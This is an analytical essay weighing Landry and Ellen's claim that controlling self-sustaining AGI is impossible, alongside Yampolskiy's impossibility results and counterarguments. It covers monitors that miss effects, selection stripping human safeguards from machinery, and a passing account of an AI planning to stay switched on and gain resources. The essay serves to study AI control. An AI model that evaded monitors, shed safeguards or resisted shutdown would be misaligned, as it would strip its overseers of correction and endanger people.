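# Forrest Landry's claim that AGI control and alignment are unsolvable, not merely unsolved

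## What Landry and Ellen claim, and how they define control, AGI and safety

The AI control problem is how to keep a very capable artificial intelligence from doing people serious harm, including harm that its builders did not foresee. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems designer, holds that the problem has no solution, whereas most technical work on it assumes that a solution exists and researchers have yet to find it. He argues that no method could keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe for humans over the long run if it sustains itself without people. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects, presented the argument to researchers in the field in a June 2023 post, *The Control Problem*.

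An unsolvable problem can look merely unsolved, sometimes for centuries. Ellen cites the inventors who kept designing perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without fuel. Conservation of energy rules out every such design. Ellen also cites the mathematician David Hilbert, who led a programme to find axioms for mathematics that never contradict each other and that settle every question. Thirty years in, Hilbert declared "We must know. We will know!", but Kurt Gödel had already found the first incompleteness theorem. It shows that any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has statements that those axioms neither prove nor refute.

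In both cases the verdict depended on exactly how the task was stated, and small changes to the statement matter. Ellen's list of impossible goals includes "formal axiomatic systems that are consistent, complete, and decidable", but Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is such a system, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Ellen also grants that some goals that once seemed impossible were achieved, such as powered flight and steering a rocket to the moon. The historical cases therefore do not show whether AI control is unsolvable or merely unsolved, though they do show that decades of work by clever people do not guarantee a solution.

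Ellen develops the comparison with perpetual motion in a later post, *Designing for Perpetual Control*. A motion machine loses energy to its surroundings and stops. A machine that keeps learning, and so keeps changing itself, would keep running but drift from how its engineers intended it to run, and their corrections would not prevent this. The comparison is suggestive, but conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, and Ellen names no comparable law for control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also argues that AI control is impossible, draws the same comparison. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the premises of a podcast interview with Yampolskiy, classes the impossibility of perpetual motion as a factual premise and its likeness to permanent AI control as a definitional one. That seems right, because the likeness states the thesis without adding evidence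 for it.

Landry came to the question from outside AI safety. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile *Forrest Landry* lists a book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, and work on large software systems for US government agencies. Ellen read a draft of his AI argument passed on by a mutual contact and found it difficult. After questioning Landry about it at length, Ellen wrote several summaries. In the comments under *The Control Problem*, Ellen credits Landry with all of the technical argument and describes the post as a translation into more intuitive terms. The definitions below are therefore Ellen's wording of Landry's ideas and do not always match them.

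The post outlines a plan for a proof. Ellen would first define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe" so that each corresponds to something observable, then state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and finally reason step by step to see whether controlling AGI contradicts its staying safe. Ellen does most of the defining, gives informal reasons for the rest and omits formal reasoning to keep the post short. The post contains no proof, yet it opens by stating flatly that "no control method exists" for the effects in question. The notice for a 2025 event, *Limits to Control Workshop*, more cautiously treats the possibility of keeping enough control over AI as a hypothesis to investigate. One commenter objected that Ellen's considerations showed at best that control was unsolvable in practice, not that it was logically impossible. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability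 would already justify restricting AI development, which may be sound policy but does not prove the claim of impossibility.

### Control

Most definitions of loss of control concern people and a machine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

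Ellen starts from a more abstract definition in a 2021 paper, *Impossibility Results in AI*, under which system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the states A wants. Ellen argues that in practice this takes a loop that senses the world, models it, simulates effects, compares them with a standard and corrects them.

In this definition, the loop runs inside the machinery and has to control the machinery's own effects on the rest of the world. A working off switch would go a long way towards control in the EU's sense, but it would not be enough for Ellen, because a system that people can switch off may still have side effects that nobody notices in time. The definition also covers alignment, the attempt to give an AI goals that suit people. Ellen reasons that an AI can act on such goals only by tracking results and correcting them, so any general limit on control also limits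 alignment. Someone who thinks that good goals would make control unnecessary would first have to dispute this step.

Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete. The whole argument depends on a further claim, called the control inequality, that the control a system can have is always less than the control that lasting safety requires.

### General AI

Ellen defines general AI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning artificial parts that learn, and that operate, maintain and reproduce themselves with no further help from humans or their living relatives. This definition is based on what a system needs, whereas definitions of AGI usually concern what a system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, presents AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because the parts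 can join up, split and copy code among themselves, so it may be unclear where one AI ends and the next begins. Under this definition, a corporation that had automated its entire production chain, including the upkeep of its own equipment, would count as general AI.

A model that depends on people to build and run its hardware is not AGI in this sense, however well it performs on tests. Ellen placed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the post appeared, in "a fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI. The definition also excludes much of what people fear from AI, such as a model that seizes power and kills most of humanity while still needing human technicians. Nor would the argument apply to a society that kept people indispensable to some part of making chips or running power stations, however capable its software became.

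Landry uses the term AGI more loosely than Ellen does. In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), he separated narrow AI, which works in a single domain, from general AI, which works in many. He was willing to describe a model that combines text, images and sound as general in that sense. A conclusion about machinery that reproduces itself does not apply to a chatbot merely because both are called AGI.

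### Staying safe

Under Ellen's definition, which concerns outcomes, AGI stays safe only if there is a guaranteed upper limit on the chance that it causes human extinction over the long term. Ellen sets aside a familiar reading of safety, in which an AI is safe if its preferences rule out killing us.

This definition doesn't require the AGI to share human values or people to live well. It would be met even if only a few people survived, in misery. Ellen justifies this low bar by saying that it makes sense to ask whether anyone survives before asking whose preferences the AGI should serve. The definition is still demanding, because the limit has to hold for every modified descendant of the first machinery and someone has to be able to establish that it does. An AGI could have the goal of keeping people alive, and act on it, but still fail to meet the definition by slowly poisoning them with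 an industrial by-product that none of its sensors detected.

### Uncontainability and substrate-needs convergence

*The Control Problem* makes two claims about AGI, the second much stronger than the first. Uncontainability is the claim that no sound guarantee can keep the long-run chance of human extinction from AGI below an acceptable bound, which Ellen calls X. (Ellen acknowledges that Yampolskiy had already used "uncontainable" for an AI that nobody can confine to a box.) Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that AGI will change the environment to suit machines until humans cannot live in it. On this account, if machine parts happen to create the conditions for their own upkeep and copying, they persist and spread, and this selection drives the change. As long as AGI persists in some form, Ellen writes, the chance of extinction tends towards certainty, and nothing could change this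 trend.

Uncontainability and substrate-needs convergence are different claims about *p(t)*, the chance that AGI has caused human extinction by time *t*. Uncontainability means that nobody can establish that *p(t)* stays below X. Substrate-needs convergence means that *p(t)* approaches 1 as *t* grows. If it does, nobody can soundly guarantee that *p(t)* stays below any bound less than 1, so substrate-needs convergence implies uncontainability.

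Uncontainability does not imply that disaster is certain. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The total risk then never reaches 2%, however long the machinery lasts. Researchers might be unable to prove that the risk falls like this, in which case uncontainability would be true even though people would very probably survive. To show that disaster is certain, Landry and Ellen need a separate argument that something keeps raising the risk, and they appeal to selection among machine parts.

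Landry also separates the steps. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he first denies that anyone can build in the constraints that would make AGI serve human interests, then argues separately that AGI is certain to go against those interests. This second claim distinguishes his position. Ellen knew of three AI safety researchers who had written about specific forms of impossibility, and all three had argued for uncontainability. Ellen's practical advice requires only uncontainability, because under the precautionary principle the lack of a guarantee is reason enough never to come near building AGI.

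Ellen expects extinction much sooner than a trend towards certainty requires. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, extinction would be certain in the limit, but the chance would take about 69 centuries to reach one half. Ellen treats the long term as infinite in theory but says the period that matters in practice is "decades to centuries". Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of such machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. In the interview, Landry speaks of a process lasting perhaps two or three generations. Ellen gives reasons to expect speed, including that factories can produce hardware in days to months while humans take decades to reproduce, but gives no calculation for the 500-year figure.

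### How the definitions changed

Ellen has repeatedly revised these terms on a reference page of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In an earlier version, *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen wrote of AGI dynamics that are "impossible to control" and defined the long term as over a thousand years. Its definition of general AI came from Landry and included the condition that nobody can decide whether the builders alone have fully defined the system's intentions. This definition already assumes a good part of the argument's conclusion.

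The current version, *Limits to Control*, which Ellen last edited in July 2025, no longer contains that clause. It replaces "AGI" with "fully autonomous AI", an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without humans or other organic life. "Long term" now means hundreds of years. Safety still means only that the AI's operations keep ambient conditions within the range humans need to survive. It lists impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to discover and verify.

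The most useful change is that the dynamics in question now "cannot be sufficiently controlled". Every control system misses something, but only a shortfall big enough to kill people matters to the thesis. However, Ellen gives no measure of how much control is sufficient, so nobody can check whether the control inequality holds.

Vagueness about control is common in the wider field. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed definitions of loss of control and found them too diverse to yield a common one. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss the subject extensively do not first establish what control is. Ellen does at least define it. Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Like Ellen, they think this takes a loop of sensing, deciding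 and intervening. But they are concerned with people getting what they want, and they allow that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree, and they assume that sensing gives only a partial picture. A system needs "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for enough capacity to counteract the disturbances from its surroundings. A thermostat has almost no information about the weather, yet it can keep a room warm if it takes readings often enough and the heater is powerful enough for a blizzard. Ellen rightly stresses that control is incomplete, but this does not prove that controlling AGI is impossible. Landry and Ellen have to show that self-sufficient learning machinery would face disturbances, many of them caused by the machinery itself, that no amount of capacity could counteract.

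## Landry's argument that control must fall short

Landry argues that the machinery's control loop will always miss some of the machinery's own effects. He then argues that selection among the machinery's parts will turn those missed effects into a steady push towards conditions that kill people. He needs both claims. Without selection, the misses might be random and cancel out, and if control missed nothing, selection would have no missed effects to act on.

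Remmelt Ellen describes the limits behind the first half as absolute. They come from physics or from the way signals carry information, so more money or better engineering would not remove them. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argued that every step of control meets an insurmountable barrier, and that any one of them would be enough to defeat safety. But the barriers he described are that certain things, such as knowing a system's inputs completely, are not always possible. It may still be possible to know the inputs well enough, so each limit might rule out adequate control or only perfect control.

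### The five limits

The control loop starts with sensing. Sensors cover only particular places, though the machinery's effects spread everywhere. Signals pick up noise on the way, compression loses detail, and no instrument registers changes below some minimum size. Ellen worries that a change too small to measure can still become large, because many natural systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow exponentially.

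Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast starts with a measurement error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every day. After about 20 days the error is as large as the quantity itself, and the forecast is useless. A sensor 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Ellen is right that better sensors cannot make long-range forecasts of such a system reliable.

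A controller may not need long-range forecasts, though. If it measures the quantity and corrects it every day, the error reaches at most two parts in a million between corrections. This works only for quantities that the controller senses, and errors in anything else keep doubling. Ellen replies to people who trust in correction that most of the machinery's effects go unsensed. She grants that machinery could measure and control temperature and pressure, but thinks that human survival also depends on countless subtler conditions that it could not track. This argument rules out adequate control only if at least one of those conditions would turn lethal with no detectable sign until it was too late to act.

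Modelling has a similar limit. A model has to be simpler than the world it describes, and here the world includes the machinery that holds the model. Ellen cites the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which is roughly that a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. Ellen doubts that machinery could hold a good enough model of its own interactions with society and the ecosystem. But working controllers leave out nearly everything, and the limit matters only where the missing detail changes the outcome. An autopilot, for example, keeps a plane level without modelling individual air molecules, because their motions average out.

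Ellen has a stronger case on simulation. The machinery's future code will depend on inputs that have not arrived yet, so nobody can simulate it now. Even existing code may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach its result faster than running it. Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

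In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a 2024 summary of the argument that Ellen helped to edit, Will Petillo compares two physical systems that differ in how predictable they are. In a gas, the chaotic motions of the molecules average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a simulation grow exponentially. Petillo asks which system the world resembles, and suggests that control would break down if it resembles the orbits. But engineers do control unstable orbits. The James Webb Space Telescope would drift out of its orbit if left alone. Its operators can't set its course years in advance, but they can keep it in place with small engine burns every few weeks.

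New code is harder to handle than an orbit because it can change the controller itself. One precaution would be to test new code before letting it run. Ellen objects that the code's full effects appear only when it runs alongside everything else, and that the machinery cannot pause all its code for inspection because the inspecting code is part of the machinery. This rules out a perfect test but leaves open whether small-scale trials would catch enough of those effects.

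Next, the loop has to compare the predicted effects with a standard. Ellen asks how the machinery would weigh very different effects against each other, and cites the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This problem is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, no fast method solves every case exactly. But fast methods can get within 1% of the best answer, or within any other chosen margin, so the difficulty is only in finding the exact best answer quickly. Ellen also thinks any standard would rest on value judgements that nobody can reconcile. However, Ellen's definition of safety requires only that humans survive, which avoids most disagreements about values.

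A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. If a stray particle flips a bit in a computer's memory, the computer can restore the bit from a copy. Harmful text is harder to identify. Ellen gives the example of the word "kill", which may appear in a film title, a plan to block a bill in parliament or a threat to someone's life. An entire industrial system that keeps changing has no correct copy to compare it with. Human survival is a clear enough outcome, but it may be very hard to tell which of today's changes threaten it.

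Finally, correction takes time, and actuators, like sensors, work only locally. How much the delay matters depends on how fast errors grow. In the illustration, correcting every 10 days would let the error reach about one part in a thousand, which might be tolerable, but correcting every 20 days would be useless. Ellen gives no such rates for the effects of self-sufficient machinery, so it is unclear whether the delay would be trivial or would make control impossible.

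### The monitoring argument

Ellen argues that adding more sensors and checking code to catch unsensed effects would make things worse. It takes many pieces of code to work out even roughly how one piece affects its surroundings when it runs on physical hardware. Those pieces have side effects of their own, which something must also track. In Ellen's view, making the machinery more capable does not help, because the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially as components are added.

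Whether the monitoring ever ends depends on how much each monitor can watch. If every component needs two monitors, and each monitor needs two more, the total grows without limit. But if one monitor can watch ten components, then 1,000 components need 100 monitors, those need ten, and those need one. A smoke alarm, for example, can cover a whole room because it detects smoke and doesn't track what each appliance is doing.

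Ellen concludes that it is contradictory to claim that a system can detect and correct *all* of its own side effects. That is convincing if "all" includes every microscopic effect, but safety might require detecting only coarse signs of trouble. Ellen answers that coarse monitoring removes the variants with detectable faults and leaves the others to spread. If so, the remaining faults would become harder and harder to find.

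### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry argues that selection favors parts that happen to promote their own upkeep and copying, so these parts spread even if no part intends this and no designer wants it. In the interview, he compared them to the first living cells, which had no wish to reproduce. Today's cells still descend from the ones that reproduced. Rutt, the host, restated the idea by supposing that there are 10,000 early AGIs in 2050 and only a few tend to expand. Those few would dominate by 2100, and Landry agreed that this was his argument.

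Substrate-needs convergence differs from instrumental convergence, a better-known argument that starts from an AI's goals. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it may plan to do both. Substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan. The substrate is the physical material of the machinery, and its needs are the conditions that keep that material working and multiplying. Giving an AI good goals might prevent instrumental convergence but would not by itself prevent substrate-needs convergence. Landry thinks that instrumental convergence would speed up substrate-needs convergence, but that machines a tenth as intelligent as people could go through the process without instrumental convergence.

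Ellen's main analogy is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite. When it infects a rat's brain, the rat loses its fear of the smell of cats and becomes attracted to the smell instead. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. Ellen argues that small variants could redirect the abilities of a very intelligent system, just as this parasite redirects the behaviour of a far more capable organism.

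Ellen also points out where the analogy fails. *Toxoplasma* harms the rat, so rats gain by resisting it. A variant that helped the machinery spread would benefit its host, so the machinery would gain nothing by resisting it. For the machinery, Ellen writes, the parasites would be the humans who hold back its growth for their own benefit, and selection would remove the safeguards those humans had built in. This is the most worrying part of the argument because it gives a reason to expect safeguards to erode. But it assumes that safeguards slow the machinery's growth and that variants without them can get started. A safeguard that destroyed such variants early would give an advantage to the variants that kept it.

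Ellen argues that selection for growth would harm people because machines and people thrive in different conditions. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, and finished chips run best when very cold, while people need to stay near room temperature. Hardware can also withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body can. But hardware does not necessarily need the extreme conditions it can withstand, and factories already melt silicon in furnaces without heating the town outside. Ellen concedes that mines, refineries and server racks may already suit machines well. Competition for energy and materials is the stronger reason to expect harm, because machinery that keeps expanding would eventually take what people live on.

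Landry expects people to start this process themselves. Companies and armies automate because they compete, and over time people drop out of designing and building machines. Rutt asked whether it would help to forbid AI systems to modify themselves or to grow without human direction. Landry accepted that this would work in the short term. But machines also influence the design of their successors through every factory and supplier involved, and he doubts that anyone could find and close all these routes for good. Each influence that gets through makes the machinery slightly better at persisting, and Landry believes that these gains accumulate, which holds only if people rarely reverse them.

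### Where the control inequality enters

Petillo lays out the whole argument in nine steps, calling the machinery "ASI", for artificial superintelligence. In condensed form they are:

1. There are fundamental limits to how fully any system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.
3. As a result, some of its subsystems eventually pursue growth more than the ASI intended.
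4. Selection favours those subsystems over ones that serve the ASI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals from selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. The subsystems that best serve their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
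9. The ASI therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Step 5 is the control inequality. Without it, the ASI could keep removing growth-seeking subsystems as they appeared, much as the immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous. Petillo makes this comparison but leaves open whether an ASI would do better or worse than the immune system, since its intelligence would help but its size and complexity would not.

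Petillo argues only that the nine steps are plausible, and does not attempt to prove step 5. But the introduction to a series of posts that begins with this summary, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, declares safe machinery of this kind impossible in principle. In the comments on Petillo's post, Ellen agreed that step 5 was the main crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not provide one and said that discussing the formal reasoning would be pointless until people understood the overall shape of the argument.

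Ellen's informal reason for step 5, given in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), is that a control algorithm works only through digital processing, while evolution works through every physical interaction between the components and their surroundings. Selection can therefore act on far more effects than control can. This may well be true, but control has to prevail only over the effects that endanger people, and the argument doesn't show that it would fail to do so.

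Suppose that one part in a million carries a harmful variant, and that the variant spreads 1% faster per generation than the rest. After about 1,400 generations, it is as common as the rest combined. But if the controller finds and removes 2% of the carriers in each generation, the variant dies out, even though the controller misses the other 98% each time. To establish step 5, Landry and Ellen would have to show that some lethal variants must always spread faster than any controller could remove them. A variant that no controller could ever detect would meet this condition, which is why so much of the case depends on undetected effects.

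### What Ellen's 2025 post adds

Ellen's fullest defence of step 5 is a July 2025 post, *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, which uses "code" to mean physical configurations of hardware as well as software. Hardware parts wear out, and their replacements differ slightly from them and from one another. Ellen argues that selection can act on these differences even if the software never changes and cannot detect them. If so, an AI could evolve even though computers already copy software almost perfectly, which some readers take as a reason it would not.

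The post also answers the objection that evolution is too crude to defeat an intelligent designer. Ellen agrees that random mutations mostly damage working code, but argues that evolution has other sources of variation. Bacteria take up useful pieces of DNA from one another, and machines could exchange working code far faster. Evolution can also build on what the machinery continues to learn. In a follow-up from September 2025, *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen accepts that evolution makes a poor and slow computer algorithm, but replies that it is a physical process that the code running inside a machine does not contain. However, fast copying would also help a controller, since a correction can spread as quickly as a fault.

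In a new argument, the controller has to keep learning to keep up with changing machinery, and has to maintain its own hardware to last. It would then count as fully autonomous AI, or become part of one, and need its own controller, which would need another, without end. One reader suggested avoiding this with a fixed controller, protected by many identical copies, that directs changing machinery. Ellen objects that a controller that stopped learning could no longer predict what the machinery would do. The regress therefore depends on how much of the controller has to change, which the post does not establish.

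Ellen adds that the gaps in the five steps of control multiply. If each step handled, say, 99% of the relevant effects, the whole loop would handle about 95%. But the loop runs repeatedly, and if each pass missed a random 5%, two passes would together miss only 0.25%. Repetition does not help if the loop misses the same effects every time, for instance because no sensor can detect them.

Ellen also disputes the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Ellen accepts that engineers might give an AI any goal at first, but doubts that every goal would last equally well, because an AI whose goal led to its own destruction would not hold that goal for long. More generally, Ellen expects selection to push the machinery towards goals that preserve and enlarge it. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations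 of intelligence and goals are possible, so both claims could be true.

### The estimate of under 500 years

Life took more than three billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction. Landry estimates that machinery would cause one in less than 500 years, which assumes much faster evolution. Ellen gives several reasons to expect this. The machinery would start with abilities that people already have, including the ability to kill on a large scale. It could send code between machines in milliseconds, while ideas take hours to spread among people. Because today's environment is so different from what machines need, Ellen also expects them to change it in larger steps than humans have.

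Another of Ellen's reasons, that hardware reproduces faster, could make a very large difference. In the example above, the variant took about 1,400 generations to become common. That is about 35,000 years for a species with 25-year generations, but a little over a century for machinery that renews its parts every month. The point about the environment is weaker, because a bigger gap also means there is more to change. In the July 2025 post, Ellen puts the time at "at most hundreds of years" but says calculating the actual rates is "above my paygrade". Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term risks, had planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

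Ellen offers one numerical argument, an extrapolation of the energy that technology uses. If this energy use kept growing exponentially, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. By a rough calculation, this would take about a hundred thousand times today's energy use, or growth of about 3% a year for four centuries. That is a good reason to think the growth must stop at some point. But the argument would apply just as well to a civilisation without AI, and it doesn't show how fast selection among machine parts would work.

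## Yampolskiy's impossibility claims and how they differ from Landry's

Roman Yampolskiy also concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but unlike Landry, he does not rely on evolution among machine parts. His main paper on the subject, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), starts with the claim that safety researchers assume the control problem has a solution, though nobody has rigorously shown that it does. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it, and he wants AI researchers to do the same.

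This demand is fair to make of people who plan to build a superintelligence, but it is an odd rule for research, because researchers usually show that a problem has a solution by finding one. Yampolskiy also takes on a burden of proof himself. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, who points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

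Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that some cases are easy. People can check every line of a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, for example, and control it completely.

### Four kinds of control

The paper distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

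Yampolskiy argues that none of these can give people both safety and control with complete certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox like "This sentence is false". Suppose someone orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it is not following the order. So no AI can carry out every possible order. But no human employee could either, and an AI that ignored only this order would be no more dangerous.

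Yampolskiy had already conceded much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey with Mario Brcic from which Ellen took the abstract definition of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that an earlier version of the proof covers only explicit control, and only under "degenerate conditions". They add that it would apply equally to controlling a human, or even oneself, and that the other three kinds of control need more research.

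Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control concerns values. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve imaginary, improved people, who might want things that are terrible for those alive now. He also argues that an adviser with exactly our values would not be very useful, so a useful one must have different values, which it would end up imposing on us. That does not follow, because a doctor can want just what the patient wants and still be useful by knowing more medicine.

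Yampolskiy regards implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." A graph in the paper shows human control falling and AI autonomy rising as systems become more capable. He treats more autonomy as synonymous with less safety, so part of the trade-off is true by definition. Yet a car that brakes by itself before hitting a pedestrian is both more autonomous and safer than one that does not.

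Yampolskiy concedes in the paper that some kinds of control may work in some situations. He also accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. In his view, even losing control would not necessarily threaten humanity's existence. But he rules out AI that is 100% safe, and he considers anything less inadequate when one mistake could kill everyone.

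He defends this standard in The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2026 interview with the cosmologist Brian Keating. If one decision in a billion is fatal to humanity and a system makes billions of decisions a minute, he says, disaster comes very quickly. At one billion decisions a minute, the chance of surviving ten minutes would be less than one in 20,000. But this calculation treats every decision as independent and equally likely to kill everyone. Most decisions could not do that, and a catastrophe that takes many steps gives people several chances to interrupt it. The real failure rate depends on the system and its safeguards, and an argument that the rate cannot be zero does not show that it must be high.

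### What the survey rules out

Brcic and Yampolskiy collect more than 40 claimed limits from fields including mathematics, economics and control theory, and sort them into five categories:

- **Deduction:** there are limits to what anyone can prove, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems.
- **Induction:** many different theories fit any finite set of observations, so past behaviour does not settle what a system will do next.
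- **Indistinguishability:** different internal states can produce the same outputs, and then no amount of output data can tell them apart.
- **Trade-offs:** some desirable properties conflict. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.
- **Intractability:** some answers exist but would take more time or memory than anyone has.

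"Impossibility Results in AI: A Survey" concludes that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will escape control. Its table lists Yampolskiy's uncontrollability proof as not rigorous. It also marks as unproven his claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

Ellen uses the good regulator theorem to support the limit on modelling, one of Landry's five limits. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this theorem applies only to optimal controllers, and that a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

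### Rice's theorem

Both Landry and Yampolskiy appeal to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

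Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm detector, which could tell for every program whether it would ever print something harmful. Take any program M and any input *i*, and write a new program N that does two things:

1. It runs M on *i* and ignores the result.
2. If M stops, it prints something harmful.

N is harmful if M stops on *i*, and harmless if M runs forever, because N then never reaches the second step. The detector's output for N would therefore show whether M stops, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the detector cannot exist. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial property of what programs compute. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to whether an AI would harm humans.

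On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry explained the theorem using the example of a message from an alien civilisation. An analyst has to decide whether the message is safe to read, but it could contain any program, so no general test can determine this. Rutt asked whether the theorem also rules out an algorithm that could determine whether an AI is aligned with humanity, and Landry said it does. He called the impossibility of safe AI "over-determined" because he thinks quantum uncertainty and the nature of causation also impose hard limits.

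The main reply is that the theorem covers all programs, while a builder needs only one. Nobody can write a perfect harm detector, but it is easy to prove that a program that only adds two numbers will never print a threat. Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems that all provably have the property.

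A standard neural network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* of them, although for 1,000 bits that is about 10^301 checks. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output it accepts. Whatever the network does, the combined system never releases an output that the judge rejects.

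They discuss the limits of their proposal in a preprint of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). An AI agent runs its network in a loop that may never stop, and a judge that checks single outputs does not check the whole run. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They accept that halting makes alignment checkable but does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

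In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy agrees that designers can in theory choose what to build, unlike the analyst in Landry's example, who has to take whatever the aliens send. But he expects that in practice designers will end up with an arbitrary AI. A leading machine learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first AGI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, so he concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

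Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build AGI or how. More importantly, the estimate turns his claim into a prediction about what people will choose. If they will probably fail to choose a provable design, that is a strong reason to worry about how they develop AI, but it does not make control impossible.

In the Keating interview, Yampolskiy goes further and says that designers could avoid the halting problem by choosing programs that halt. He adds that none of the impossibility results he has collected is crucial to his argument. He worries that nobody can predict what a system that learns and improves itself will do, so nobody knows what to test for.

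Yampolskiy gave a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting a system's actions precisely and consistently. Yampolskiy himself notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win. Safety depends on broader predictions of this kind, such as that a system will not kill anyone, and the proof does not rule them out.

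### Self-modification and effects in the world

Proving things about a program is harder if the program will rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against Melo and colleagues that halting provides a guarantee about only one fixed system. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. Adding an AI supervisor does not help, in his view, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor. He concludes that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates.

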